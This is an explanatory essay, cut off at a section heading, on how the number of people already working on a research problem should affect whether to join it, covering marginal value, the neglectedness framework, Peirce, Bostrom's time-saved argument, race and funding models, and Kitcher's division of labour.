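# How the number of people already working on a result should affect the choice to work on it

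## The value of a result and the value of one more person working on it

Researchers and their funders cannot pursue every question worth answering, so they have to choose. Economists, philosophers of science and charitable funders have argued that choosing only by how valuable each answer would be ignores crowding, which is the amount of effort that others are putting, or will put, into the same result. A valuable result may already have so many people working on it that one more changes very little.

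Suppose a biologist could go into either cancer or tuberculosis research. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people, which is a reason to choose cancer. But cancer research also gets about a hundred times as much money. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, puts the figures at over $80 billion a year for cancer and $800 million for tuberculosis. That is about twelve times as much research money per death. This doesn't show that the biologist would do more good in tuberculosis, because that depends on how much one more researcher would add in each field, and funding per death is at most a hint about that.

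### Total, average and marginal value

Suppose the biologist has narrowed the choice to one cancer question and one tuberculosis question. To use invented numbers, answering the cancer question would be worth 100 units of whatever the biologist cares about, and forty people are already working on it. Answering the tuberculosis question would be worth 30 units, and four people are already working on it. Each person, including the biologist, has an independent 5% chance of answering the question they work on, and finding the same answer twice adds nothing.

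| | Cancer question | Tuberculosis question |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the answer | 100 | 30 |
| People already working on it | 40 | 4 |
| Chance that they find the answer | 87% | 19% |
| Total value of their work | 87.1 | 5.6 |
| Average value per person | 2.18 | 1.39 |
| Marginal value of one more person | 0.64 | 1.22 |

The cancer question has a higher total value (what all the effort yields together) and a higher average value (the total divided by the number of people) than the tuberculosis question. Its marginal value, the difference that one more unit of effort makes, is lower. The biologist controls only her own time, so she should decide by marginal value and go into tuberculosis.

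The other forty all fail with probability 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%. The biologist's success matters only if they do, and she succeeds 5% of the time. She therefore raises the chance of an answer by about 0.64 percentage points, and because the answer is worth 100, her expected contribution is 0.64. On the tuberculosis question, the other four all fail 81% of the time, so if she succeeds, she will usually be the only one who does.

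Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with her work and what would have happened without it. If she solves the cancer question, there is still an 87% chance that somebody else would have solved it. A researcher who credited herself with the full value of anything she found would value the cancer question at 5 units and the tuberculosis question at 1.5, so she would join the many people already working on the cancer question.

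The table is based on a return function, which gives the chance of success, or the amount of progress, for any number of people working on a problem. Here it is 1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup> for n people. This function has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. The first person on the cancer question adds 5 units, and the forty-first adds 0.64. Other return functions behave differently. If the tuberculosis question needed a team of ten before anyone could run the first experiment, a fifth person would add nothing, even though few people were working on it.

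The value of the answer still matters. If 27 people were working on the cancer question instead of 40, the biologist would add 1.25 units there, slightly more than in tuberculosis. With 28 people, she would add 1.19 units, slightly less than in tuberculosis. The table doesn't account for timing, however. A forty-first researcher may help produce an answer sooner than the others would have reached it anyway, and in some models of research, including Owen Cotton-Barratt's, that speedup is the whole value of a discovery.

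### The three-factor formula

Hardly anyone who compares real problems knows the return function, so people estimate marginal value in pieces. The best-known way of doing this comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It multiplies three ratios, for importance, tractability and neglectedness:

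$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}\times\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}}\times\frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra person}}$$

The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel, leaving good done per extra person (or per extra dollar). If 100 people work on a problem, one more is a 1% increase. If a 1% increase solves 0.1% of the problem, and each percent solved is worth 50 units of good, the extra person adds 50 × 0.1 × 1 = 5 units. With 1,000 people, one more is only a 0.1% increase, and the same calculation gives 0.5 units.

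The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, turns the ratios into scores, under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. Its scoring tables leave room for very unequal ranges:

| Factor | In plain words | Lowest to highest score | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (scale) | How good would it be to solve the whole problem? | 100 to 10 billion years of healthy life saved each year, or an equivalent | 8 |
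| Tractability (solvability) | What share would doubling the effort solve? | 0.01% to 100% | 4 |
| Neglectedness | How much effort goes into it now? | $100 billion a year down to $100,000 or less | 6 |

These ranges come from a rubric, not from measurements across a sample of problems. 80,000 Hours does not believe that problems differ as much as the summed scores imply. It is also wary of giving the highest neglectedness scores. Unless it has searched comprehensively, it assumes that at least $1 million a year goes into any problem, because someone usually turns out to be working on it.

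Tractability may vary less than the table allows. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, estimates that it varies in practice by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Kwa starts from a problem on which doubling the resources gives a 10% chance of a solution. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare among those that are also large and neglected. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and Kwa thinks that most problems soluble in principle are easier than that. If so, differences in crowding, which can reach a factor of a thousand or more, will often outweigh differences in tractability when people rank problems.

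The argument needs logarithmic returns, though, where every doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. The algebra in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (2022), by MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, shows how much this matters. If W is the work going into a problem and X is progress on it, then neglectedness is 1/W, and tractability is the progress that comes from a given proportional increase in W. With logarithmic returns, X = a log W, so tractability is the constant a and one more unit of work adds a/W. One more person therefore makes a tenth of the difference when ten times as many people are already working on the problem. With linear returns, X = W, so tractability is W. It rises exactly as fast as neglectedness falls, so the last person to join achieves as much as the average one, and the number of people already working on the problem shouldn't affect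 the choice.

The formula cannot by itself show that crowding matters. It holds by definition for every possible return function, as the forum writer finm (2024) points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*. It can guide the choice only with an added assumption about how tractability changes as more people join a field.

### What "neglected" means

People who use the formula mean different things by its last factor. Caspar Oesterheld distinguishes three meanings in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017).

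A cause can be neglected in three senses. The first is that it has room for promising work, so that more resources would let more good projects go ahead. This is close to marginal value itself. The second is that someone cares about the cause much more than the rest of society does. A person who values the interests of future generations a hundred times as highly as the average person might expect to find good opportunities that others have passed over. The third is that few people or dollars are now going into the cause. Oesterheld regards the last two as stand-ins for the first, which is what people ultimately want to know, and suspects that most people use them because they are easier to measure.

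From here on, a result is more neglected the fewer people are already working on it, so neglectedness is the opposite of crowding. This definition is useful because two people can agree on the count while disagreeing about whether it matters. If a neglected problem were instead defined as one with room for promising work, it would be true by definition that neglected problems are good ones to work on.

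Even counting the people working on a problem takes some judgement. Only a handful of institutes study how to prevent the causes of ageing, but 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on it probably comes from biomedical researchers working on something else. It leaves this indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and tries to correct for it under solvability. It also admits that it has no general method for dealing with future effort. Crowding, as used here, includes future effort because people who arrive after a newcomer can make her redundant.

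### From Peirce to effective altruism

The reasoning is much older than the movement that made it popular. In 1879 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who worked for the United States Coast Survey, published a short *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*. He asked how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge out of a fixed amount of money, time and energy. He measured the state of knowledge on a question by its "probable error", roughly how far off the best current answer is likely to be. He defined the economic urgency of a question as the benefit of the next small reduction in that error, divided by the money, time and energy the reduction would take.

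The rule is to work on the most urgent question first. Its urgency falls as the work goes on, because each gain in precision takes more resources than the last and is worth less. When another question becomes equally urgent, the investigator works on both, at rates that keep their urgency equal, and adds further questions in the same way. Peirce later restated the rule without the symbols in *Economy of Research*, where he said to begin with the study that yields the most for the resources spent and continue until starting another would yield as much. An economist would now say that marginal value should be equal across all the questions under study.

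Peirce applied the theory to the Coast Survey's pendulum work. In the note, he worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time between swinging a reversible pendulum with its heavy end up and with its heavy end down. In the ideal case, the time for each position should be proportional to the distance between the point of support and the centre of mass.

On Peirce's assumptions, urgency rises in proportion to the value of the answer, but with somewhere between the third and the fourth power of the remaining error. Halving the value of an answer therefore halves the urgency, while halving the remaining error cuts it to between an eighth and a sixteenth of what it was. If this applies to the biologist's choice, how much is already known matters far more than the value of the answer. But Peirce derived those powers from the theory of errors in repeated measurements, and they may not apply to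 the search for a proof or a drug.

Another difference is that Peirce's urgency depends on how much ignorance remains about a question, whereas 80,000 Hours' neglectedness score depends on how many people or dollars are at work on it. The two usually agree, as in Peirce's example of chemistry, where Wollaston made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray and a thousand well-equipped chemists could no longer match them. But if a thousand people have worked on a question and made no headway, it is as urgent as before by Peirce's measure, even though it scores low on neglectedness.

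The note ends with a warning that the theory assumes investigators who want the truth. Peirce wrote that the economics are "entirely different" for those who want personal distinction, and added dryly that such people seemed to understand that well enough already.

According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), hardly anyone took up the theory for about a century, until the philosopher Nicholas Rescher revived it in the 1970s and argued that important findings grow steadily more expensive. Historians of economics have since praised it. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks the note could be called the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

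Cotton-Barratt drew on Rescher's work for examples of logarithmic returns in science, one link between that work and effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky came to the subject from grant-making. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013), he set out to find causes with unusually little philanthropic money and presence for their importance and tractability, and proposed asking who else was working on each one. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry credits Cotton-Barratt with the version that uses ratios, from late 2014, and 80,000 Hours published its presentation of the framework in 2016.

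### How far crowding should steer the choice

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about how much crowding should matter. 80,000 Hours' *The Road Less Travelled* gives it great weight and advises favouring less crowded work as a general policy. Its main example is the neglected tropical diseases. Drug companies were giving the treatments away, and distributing them cost about 50p per person per year. 80,000 Hours attributes this opportunity to the lack of attention. Coefficient Giving takes a milder position. It still prefers neglected causes, other things being equal, but over the past decade it has come to give more weight to importance, and it will fund work in a crowded field if it finds a good enough gap.

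Others hold that the number of people working on a problem is a poor guide to the value of adding one more. Two early examples from the Effective Altruism Forum are *Against neglectedness* (Arepo, 2017) and *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* (sbehmer, 2018). While sbehmer grants that returns may diminish within each problem, he or she denies that a newcomer must therefore achieve more by working on the less crowded of two problems.

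Some research may need many people, in which case returns would increase up to some size of group, with each further unit of effort adding more than the one before. 80,000 Hours doubts that this is common, except perhaps at very small scales, but a commenter on Kwa's essay gave the COVID vaccine as a large-scale example. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, so the problem was completely neglected. Yet going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing directly, since neither sum could get doses to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made an appreciable difference. Early work on such a problem is useful mainly if it brings in the rest of the money.

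## The argument that a discovery is worth only the time it saves

The cancer and tuberculosis table left out timing. If the people already working on a question would eventually answer it anyway, a newcomer can add only acceleration, meaning how much sooner the result arrives because of her work.

### Bostrom's claim and the Fields Medal

The best-known statement of this view is in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that would be far more intelligent than people. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014). Bostrom opens with a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, indicates two things about the winner: "that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't."

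Bostrom argues that a discovery moves information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is the value of having the information between those dates. He isn't claiming that the medallists' theorems are unimportant. Suppose a theorem is worth 10 units a year to its users, and somebody else would have proved it three years later. The first proof is then worth 30 units, even if people go on using the theorem for centuries.

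On this view, getting a result slightly sooner can still be very valuable if someone uses it at once. Bostrom says the use can be a practical application or further theoretical work, but that further theoretical work makes a slightly earlier result valuable only if that work is itself important and urgent.

One of Häggström's readers gave an example of how hard this is to judge. Google's search engine relied, at least at first, on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices that was then roughly a century old. Google would have lost nothing if mathematicians had found the theorem fifty years later, but would have had to do without it if they had taken two hundred years longer. The reader doubted that anyone could work out in advance which results can wait. Häggström agreed that this is very difficult, but replied that researchers have to choose their problems anyway and may as well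 choose as sensibly as they can.

Bostrom argues that if much more capable minds are coming, whether artificial or enhanced human ones, they will answer the "eternal questions" of philosophy and mathematics better than anyone can now. He concludes that people could put off some of those questions for a while and work on making sure that such successors arrive and are competent. In a footnote he says he means only a shift at the margin by some of the best minds, not that nobody should do pure mathematics or philosophy.

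*Superintelligence 29*, the notes of an online reading group on the chapter, restates the advice as a preference for time-sensitive problems over timeless ones. One participant disagreed completely, arguing that the book's hardest questions are philosophical ones about what "value" means, and that philosophy ought to catch up before science goes any faster. This participant seems to me to disagree more with how Bostrom would sort the problems than with his test, since Bostrom accepts that some philosophy is urgent.

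We can apply Bostrom's measure to a recent case, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so the early gain was mainly the proof itself and whatever they can learn from it.

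The time saved depends on when the hypothesis would have been proved if Alpöge had worked on something else, which is hard to say. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had until recently expected it to remain unproved until 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested a month before the proof that people and AI might prove it by 2050. The proof came 9 years before the first date and 24 before the second, but the time saved may be much smaller, because a rival company may have been close. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version on 6 October.

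Alessandro Masullo had also been working on the problem, without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford made public Masullo's 900-page draft proof. Readers have since found potential problems in the draft, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. If Masullo can fix them quickly, Alpöge may have saved only months.

Bostrom's advice to wait looks better after that autumn than it did in 2014. From September, AI helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics. A mathematician who took up one of them in 2014 and solved it in 2024 would have worked for ten years to give the world the answer about two years early. Whether she should have followed Bostrom's advice also depends on what she would have achieved on the problems he thought urgent.

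If a discovery only changes when a result arrives, it can also do harm by making it arrive early. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what would happen if all progress came a year earlier. If humanity ends on a fixed date, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality, which is probably higher. If progress causes the end, for instance through a weapon that somebody is bound to invent, then the end also comes a year sooner, and people lose a year without gaining one. Ord doesn't say which is more likely.

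*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023) compares the historical benefits of science with forecasts of new dangers. It finds that science spending has a high return, but that the case for it is much less clear if faster science might derail advanced civilisation. Neither work is about single discoveries, most of which do not affect how humanity ends. The calculations below assume that it is better to make a discovery sooner.

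### Calculus, oxygen and information theory

History offers some evidence about how much time famous discoverers saved. The researcher John Wentworth, in *Leading The Parade*, compares many of them to the person who walks at the front of a marching band. If the leader turned down a side street, the band would continue on the planned route. A scientist who leads the parade is slightly ahead of other people going the same way.

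Wentworth's main example is calculus. Newton and Leibniz developed it independently at around the same time, so mathematics would have had it about as soon without Newton. Similarly, Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772 and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774, so Scheele was at most about two years ahead, although the discovery mattered enormously to chemistry.

Wentworth's example at the other extreme is information theory, the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the foundations about twenty years earlier, but nobody else made significant progress towards Shannon's core ideas in between. Wentworth knows of no new tool, data or demand that suddenly made those ideas possible to discover. He concludes that without Shannon, someone else would probably have taken decades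 to develop the theory.

So he looks for two signs that a discovery would have come soon anyway. One is that somebody else made it at the same time or earlier. The other is that it came very soon after something that made it possible, such as a new instrument. He thinks most famous discoveries show at least one of these signs, but says he has never seen anybody check this systematically. He would like someone to take a long list of discoveries, estimate for each whether the delay would have been months, years or decades, and sort the list. A later section discusses how common multiple discovery is.

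Both signs can mislead. Once Shannon had published, anyone working towards the same theory had good reason to stop. Historians may never hear of such people, so the lack of a second discoverer is weaker evidence than it looks. An earlier discoverer may not count for much either, because information has not really arrived until someone picks it up. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists took little notice until others rediscovered them in 1900.

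Häggström found a puzzle in Bostrom's measure. A group of two mathematicians and a group of three announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that a second proof adds nothing and that a proof would have taken another ten years if neither group had found one. Each paper is then worth nothing by Bostrom's measure, because the other group had a proof that day anyway, but the two papers together are worth ten years.

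Häggström finds this strange, because each paper contains the whole of what people wanted. Valuing papers this way is a bad way to share out credit, since the shares don't add up to the total. (Shapley values, a different way of dividing credit, do add up.) But on these assumptions, nothing would have been lost if one group had worked on something else. Neither group could have known that when it started, though. A researcher choosing a problem can't know who will finish when, so she needs to know how much time she can expect to save.

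### A race with N people in it

Suppose that N people are working on a problem, and that each has a 2% chance of solving it in any year, whatever the others do. Treating the 2% as a steady rate, one person working alone takes 50 years on average, two people take 25, and N people take 50/N. A newcomer with the same chance as the rest therefore shortens the expected wait by

$$\frac{50}{N}-\frac{50}{N+1}=\frac{50}{N(N+1)}\text{ years.}$$

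| People already working (N) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wait without the newcomer | 50 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| Expected wait with her | 25 years | 4.5 years | just under 6 months |
| Time saved | 25 years | about 5.5 months | under 2 days |
| Time saved per year of her work | 1 year | 1/10 of a year | 1/100 of a year |

The time saved falls roughly with the square of N. Going from one person to a hundred cuts it by a factor of about 5,000. But this makes crowding look worse than it is, because the newcomer also gives up less time when more people are working on the problem. She can expect to work for 25 years alongside one other person, but if there are a hundred others, somebody will probably solve the problem within months, and she can then move on to something else.

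She works, on average, for as long as the problem lasts, which is 50/(N + 1) years. Dividing the time saved by the time she works gives

$$\frac{50}{N(N+1)}\div\frac{50}{N+1}=\frac{1}{N}.$$

If N people are already working on a result, each year of a newcomer's work brings it forward by 1/N years. This is true however hard the problem is. If it were ten times harder, everybody would work on it ten times as long, and the newcomer would save ten times as much time in total.

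The newcomer's work also frees some of the others' time. The problem takes 50 person-years on average however many people share the work, so each year she puts in spares the others a year between them. With ten others, her four and a half years spare each of them about five and a half months. If she cares as much about what they do next as about what she does, this is a benefit of joining that a count of the time saved leaves out.

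### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, considers the same question for money and drops the assumption that the problem's difficulty is known. In the model, the solution arrives all at once, when total spending reaches some unknown amount. Past spending is z, and p is the chance that the solution arrives by the time total spending reaches some upper limit y. Each doubling of the total between z and y is equally likely to bring the solution. One more dollar now then has a chance k/z of producing the solution, where k = p/log(y/z) and log is the natural logarithm.

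In the first model, a single funder pays for all the research and must decide whether to spend a dollar this year or next. The total spent by the end of next year will be the same either way, so spending now gains only a chance of having the solution a year earlier. If B is the benefit of having it for that year, the expected gain is kB/z, and the funder should spend the dollar now if this exceeds the interest it would otherwise earn. Past effort matters because the more the funder has already spent without success, the less likely the next dollar is to produce the solution.

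Spending should therefore continue until total spending, z, reaches kB/i, where B is the yearly benefit of a solution and i is the interest rate. Cotton-Barratt sets i at 3% and k at 1/15, which corresponds to about an even chance of success before total spending has grown a thousandfold, and calculates that the funder should spend a total of about twice the yearly benefit.

The second model includes other funders, who will spend R(n) dollars in year n whatever the newcomer does. An extra dollar she spends now permanently raises the total spent. If the solution comes in year n, that dollar equals 1/R(n) of that year's spending, so it brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) years. This is the same rule as in the race, with dollars in place of people.

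To turn this into a usable formula, Cotton-Barratt assumes that spending grows at a steady rate f, and that a year's earlier solution is worth the same B in today's money whenever it comes. The chance of a solution is then about the same each year, roughly pf/log(y/z), until spending reaches y. The time that today's dollar saves gets smaller at rate f, because R keeps growing. Adding up all the years multiplies the first year's value by about 1/f, so f cancels out and leaves

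$$\text{value of an extra dollar}\approx\frac{Bp}{R\,\log(y/z)},$$

where R is now the current annual spending. Past spending matters only through the logarithm. Someone who thinks the problem might need 10,000 times the spending so far, instead of 100 times, gets half the value if p stays the same. A hundredfold increase in R, by contrast, divides the value by a hundred.

Cotton-Barratt's example is nuclear fusion. He puts current spending at $5 billion a year, the benefit of a solution at $1,000 billion a year, and the chance of success at 50% by the time total spending is a hundred times what it was. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so an extra dollar is worth

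$$\frac{1{,}000\times0.5}{5\times4.6}\approx\$22.$$

These are illustrative figures from 2014, and the $1,000 billion was a guess. If the true benefit were a tenth of that, the answer would be about $2. The calculation is a reason to look harder at fusion, and Cotton-Barratt uses it only for that.

The two models can give the same advice. Suppose that fusion spending had been growing at 3% a year. Total spending to date would then be about $167 billion, and the single funder's formula gives a gain of about 65 cents for spending a dollar this year instead of next, about 22 times the 3 cents of interest it would earn at 3%. The models give different advice when current effort in a field differs from past effort. If hundreds of people worked on a problem for decades and then gave up, z is large and R is small. A newcomer has hardly any competition and could make the solution arrive much sooner,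 but the earlier failures suggest that it is still a long way off.

Cotton-Barratt also counts the money that an earlier solution frees for other funders to use elsewhere, just as the newcomer in the race freed her colleagues' time. He thinks this will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two for a problem worth working on. In the fusion example, it adds only about 9 cents to the $22 if the freed money does 80% as much good as the newcomer's own money would and spending grows at the interest rate.

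He thinks the assumptions usually make the result wrong by no more than a factor of two or three. He wouldn't use the model as it stands for some problems, such as sending people to other stars. Nobody expects to solve that soon, so it would be wrong to assume that the next doubling of effort is as promising as later ones.

### When the answer has to come by a certain date

Sometimes an answer is useful only if it comes in time. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of breaking a cipher to read one particular message. Bostrom views some AI safety questions in much the same way, because people need the answers before they build the systems.

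Take the race again, with each person having a 2% chance a year, and suppose that the answer is worthless after ten years. What matters now is the chance that somebody finds it within the ten years. As with the cancer question, the newcomer's success matters only if all the others fail, so she adds

$$e^{-0.2N}\left(1-e^{-0.2}\right)$$

to that chance. The first factor is the probability that the N others all fail, and the second is the probability that she succeeds.

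| Percentage points the newcomer adds | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person has a 2% chance a year | 15 | 2.5 | almost 0 |
| The problem is 100 times harder | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Even chance of either | 7.5 | 1.3 | 0.08 |

In the first row, crowding matters far more than the 1/N rule implies. The chance that a hundred people all fail is about two in a billion, so a newcomer adds almost nothing. In the second row, crowding hardly matters. Each person's chance of success is so small that even a hundred people will probably fail, and a newcomer adds nearly as much to a group of a hundred as to a single person.

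Researchers seldom know which row describes their problem. If a newcomer thinks the two equally likely, her expected contribution is their average, shown in the bottom row. It falls by a factor of about 90 as N goes from 1 to 100, which is roughly a 1/N decline. With a hundred people already at work, practically all of her contribution comes from the possibility that the problem is much harder than it looks. If the difficulty could lie anywhere in a wide range, with each power of ten equally likely, the decline is almost exactly 1/N.

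The 1/N rule works for a problem with a deadline only when people are very unsure how hard the problem is. Someone deciding whether to join a hundred others should stay away if there is good reason to think they will succeed in time, but should mostly ignore their number if there is good reason to think they will probably fail.

### Objections to the race

In the race, everyone in a field is equally likely to solve the problem, but very few people may be able to solve it. Perhaps only a handful of Newton's contemporaries could have invented calculus. After Darwin and Wallace first published the theory of natural selection together, more than a year passed before *On the Origin of Species* came out, and apparently no third person published a version of the theory in that time. If both men had worked on something else, biologists might have waited a long time for the theory.

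This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that when two people make a discovery, many others must have been close to it. It does less to show that Newton or Darwin individually saved much time, since each had a rival who made the same discovery. For a newcomer, the other researchers' chances of success matter more than their number. If people differ in ability, the years saved by each year of her work equal her own yearly chance of success divided by the combined yearly chance of all the others. In a field of a hundred people where only five have any real prospect, she saves a fifth of a year for each year she works if she is as good as those five, and almost nothing if she is like the other ninety-five.

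In the race, the world also ends up with the same thing whoever wins. That is roughly right for a theorem, although even there Häggström says it is plainly false that a second, different proof has no value. It may be quite wrong for a technology. Several substances raise the octane rating of petrol, and if one without lead had become the standard first, a great many people might have escaped lead poisoning. Once engineers have years of experience with one design, a rival that might have been just as good has trouble catching up. A person who gets there six months early could then affect what people use for decades, which is worth far more than six months' benefit. But she would have to choose the better design before anyone has much experience with either, and getting there first with the worse one does lasting harm.

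Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funders won't respond to new work, but he points out that they might. The work may attract more money by showing that a problem is worth taking seriously, or it may use up the best opportunities and lead others to spend elsewhere. He expects little response in the very short term, possibly some extra money in the medium term, and perhaps some money moving elsewhere in the long term. Earlier money is worth more, so the order of these effects matters as well as the total amount spent.

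In the race with ten people, a newcomer saves about five and a half months. If her arrival persuades one more person to join, the two together save ten months. If it persuades one of the ten to leave, she saves no time, and the benefit of her joining is whatever that person does instead. The same thing happens when she takes a university's only post in the subject and it would otherwise have gone to someone else. The number of people working on the problem stays at ten, and her contribution to solving it depends on how much better she is at the job than the runner-up.

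## The argument from diminishing returns

In the race, the hundredth person was as likely to solve the problem in any given year as the first, and added little only because somebody else would probably solve it soon anyway. An extra person may also add little because the people already at work have used up most of what their approach or field has to offer.

### One molecule, two methods

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays and use the pictures to rule out bonding patterns, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use them. They never find the structure, because only model-building could have revealed it.

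Each chemist judged the methods correctly, but together they bet everything on one of them. To work out how they should have divided themselves, Kitcher gives each method this return function for n people:

$$p\,(1-e^{-kn}).$$

Here p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited people, and k is how quickly the chance of success approaches p as people are added. With k = 0.05, the curve is almost the same as the one for the cancer question, except that it levels off at p, because the method may not work at all. Every fourteen additional people close about half of the remaining gap between the chance of success and p.

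At the best split, the next person would add the same amount to either method. If n of the N chemists use X-rays, this happens when p₁e<sup>−kn</sup> = p₂e<sup>−k(N−n)</sup>, and taking logarithms gives

$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}.$$

Suppose that p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and that k is 0.05 for both.

| | 10 chemists | 100 chemists |
|---|---|---|
| Best number using X-rays | 10 | 57 |
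| Chance of an answer if all use X-rays | 24% | 60% |
| Chance if 6 in 10, or 57 in 100, use X-rays | 21% | 83% |

For ten chemists, the formula gives about 12, which is more chemists than there are, so all ten should use X-rays. Splitting up would lower their chance of success. But if a hundred chemists all use X-rays, their chance of success is 23 percentage points lower than with the best split.

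X-rays start out twice as promising as model-building, but become half as promising once fourteen people are using them. The first fourteen chemists should therefore use X-rays, the fifteenth should build models, and later arrivals should alternate. However many chemists join after that, about fourteen more should use X-rays than build models, so a group of a thousand should have about 507 on X-rays and 493 on models.

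In this model, a method is too crowded when it leads the alternative by more than (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/k people. Whether a method is too crowded therefore depends on k as well as on the number of people. If k were a tenth as large for both methods, the right lead would be 139, which is more than the total number of chemists, so all hundred should use X-rays.

If all hundred chemists are using X-rays, the last of them adds about 0.02 percentage points to the chance of an answer. That chemist would add about 1.5 points by building models instead. So a newcomer to a crowded problem may still contribute a lot by choosing a neglected approach. How much she adds depends on how many people are using her approach, as well as how many are working on the problem.

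Kitcher adds the two methods' chances together, which is correct only if they can't both succeed. He says dropping this assumption makes the algebra much longer but leads to similar conclusions. Dropping the assumption does make splitting up less valuable, though. If the methods succeed or fail independently, each p in the formula for n becomes p/(1 − p), and the best split is about 63 to 37. The chance of an answer is then 68%, only about 8 percentage points higher than if everyone used X-rays.

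Other return functions are possible. Stephen Stich pointed out to Kitcher that extra people can do harm, for example if the method is to observe animals that a crowd would disturb. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people use them (see the next section). He suggests that competition for credit might lead chemists to split up between methods, which a later section covers.

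### From one problem to a whole field

Researchers often have to choose a field before they choose a method, and a field contains many problems. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* argues that the returns to work in a field will usually be roughly logarithmic, at least over a wide middle range. If so, a newcomer to a field ten times as large makes about a tenth of the difference.

He assumes that the field has many dissimilar problems, each of which needs solving only once. He also assumes that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten, that harder and easier problems are equally valuable on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others.

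To see why this gives logarithmic returns, suppose a field has ten problems that take about one year of work each, ten that take about ten years and ten that take about a hundred. If people solve the easiest first, the first ten take 10 years of work in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each group is worth about the same but takes ten times as much work as the one before. Returns diminish because the early arrivals solve the easiest problems, even though nobody duplicates anyone else's work.

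People may not tackle problems in that order, however. Cotton-Barratt considers three possibilities:

- If they know both the value and the difficulty of every problem, they can start with the ones that give the most benefit for the effort.
- If they know only the difficulties, they can start with the easiest.
- If they know neither, they might work on all the problems at once, with equal effort on each.

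Real researchers know something about their problems but not everything, so he expects their results to fall somewhere between those from tackling problems in the best order and those from working on everything at once.

He tests this with a field of 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes 1 unit of effort and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes about 125 units. Because they are equally valuable, the best order is to solve the easiest first.

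| Total effort so far | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, easiest first | 49 | 80 | 94 |
| Effort needed for one more | 11 | 50 | 98 |
| Problems solved, all at once | 16 | 58 | 81 |
| Effort needed for one more | 9 | 34 | 47 |

If returns were exactly logarithmic, the effort needed for one more solution would rise fivefold between 200 and 1,000 units and double between 1,000 and 2,000. Solving the easiest problems first gives very close to these increases. When people work on all the problems at once, the effort rises about fourfold and then by a factor of only 1.4, so a newcomer's contribution falls more slowly than it would under logarithmic returns.

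The difference arises because the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer problems as they solve the others. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, because more work in a field usually seems to raise more questions. He suggests one possible exception, the classification of finite simple groups, in which mathematicians set out to list all the basic building blocks of symmetry. The difference is also smaller in a larger field. With 200 problems on the same scale, the effort needed for one more solution rises by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units.

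The law is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field, when there aren't similar numbers of problems at each level of difficulty. It also fails if one discovery is worth far more than the rest, because returns then jump when somebody makes it. If the easiest discoveries are also the most valuable, as Cotton-Barratt says they sometimes are, returns should diminish faster than the law predicts.

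### What the data on fields show

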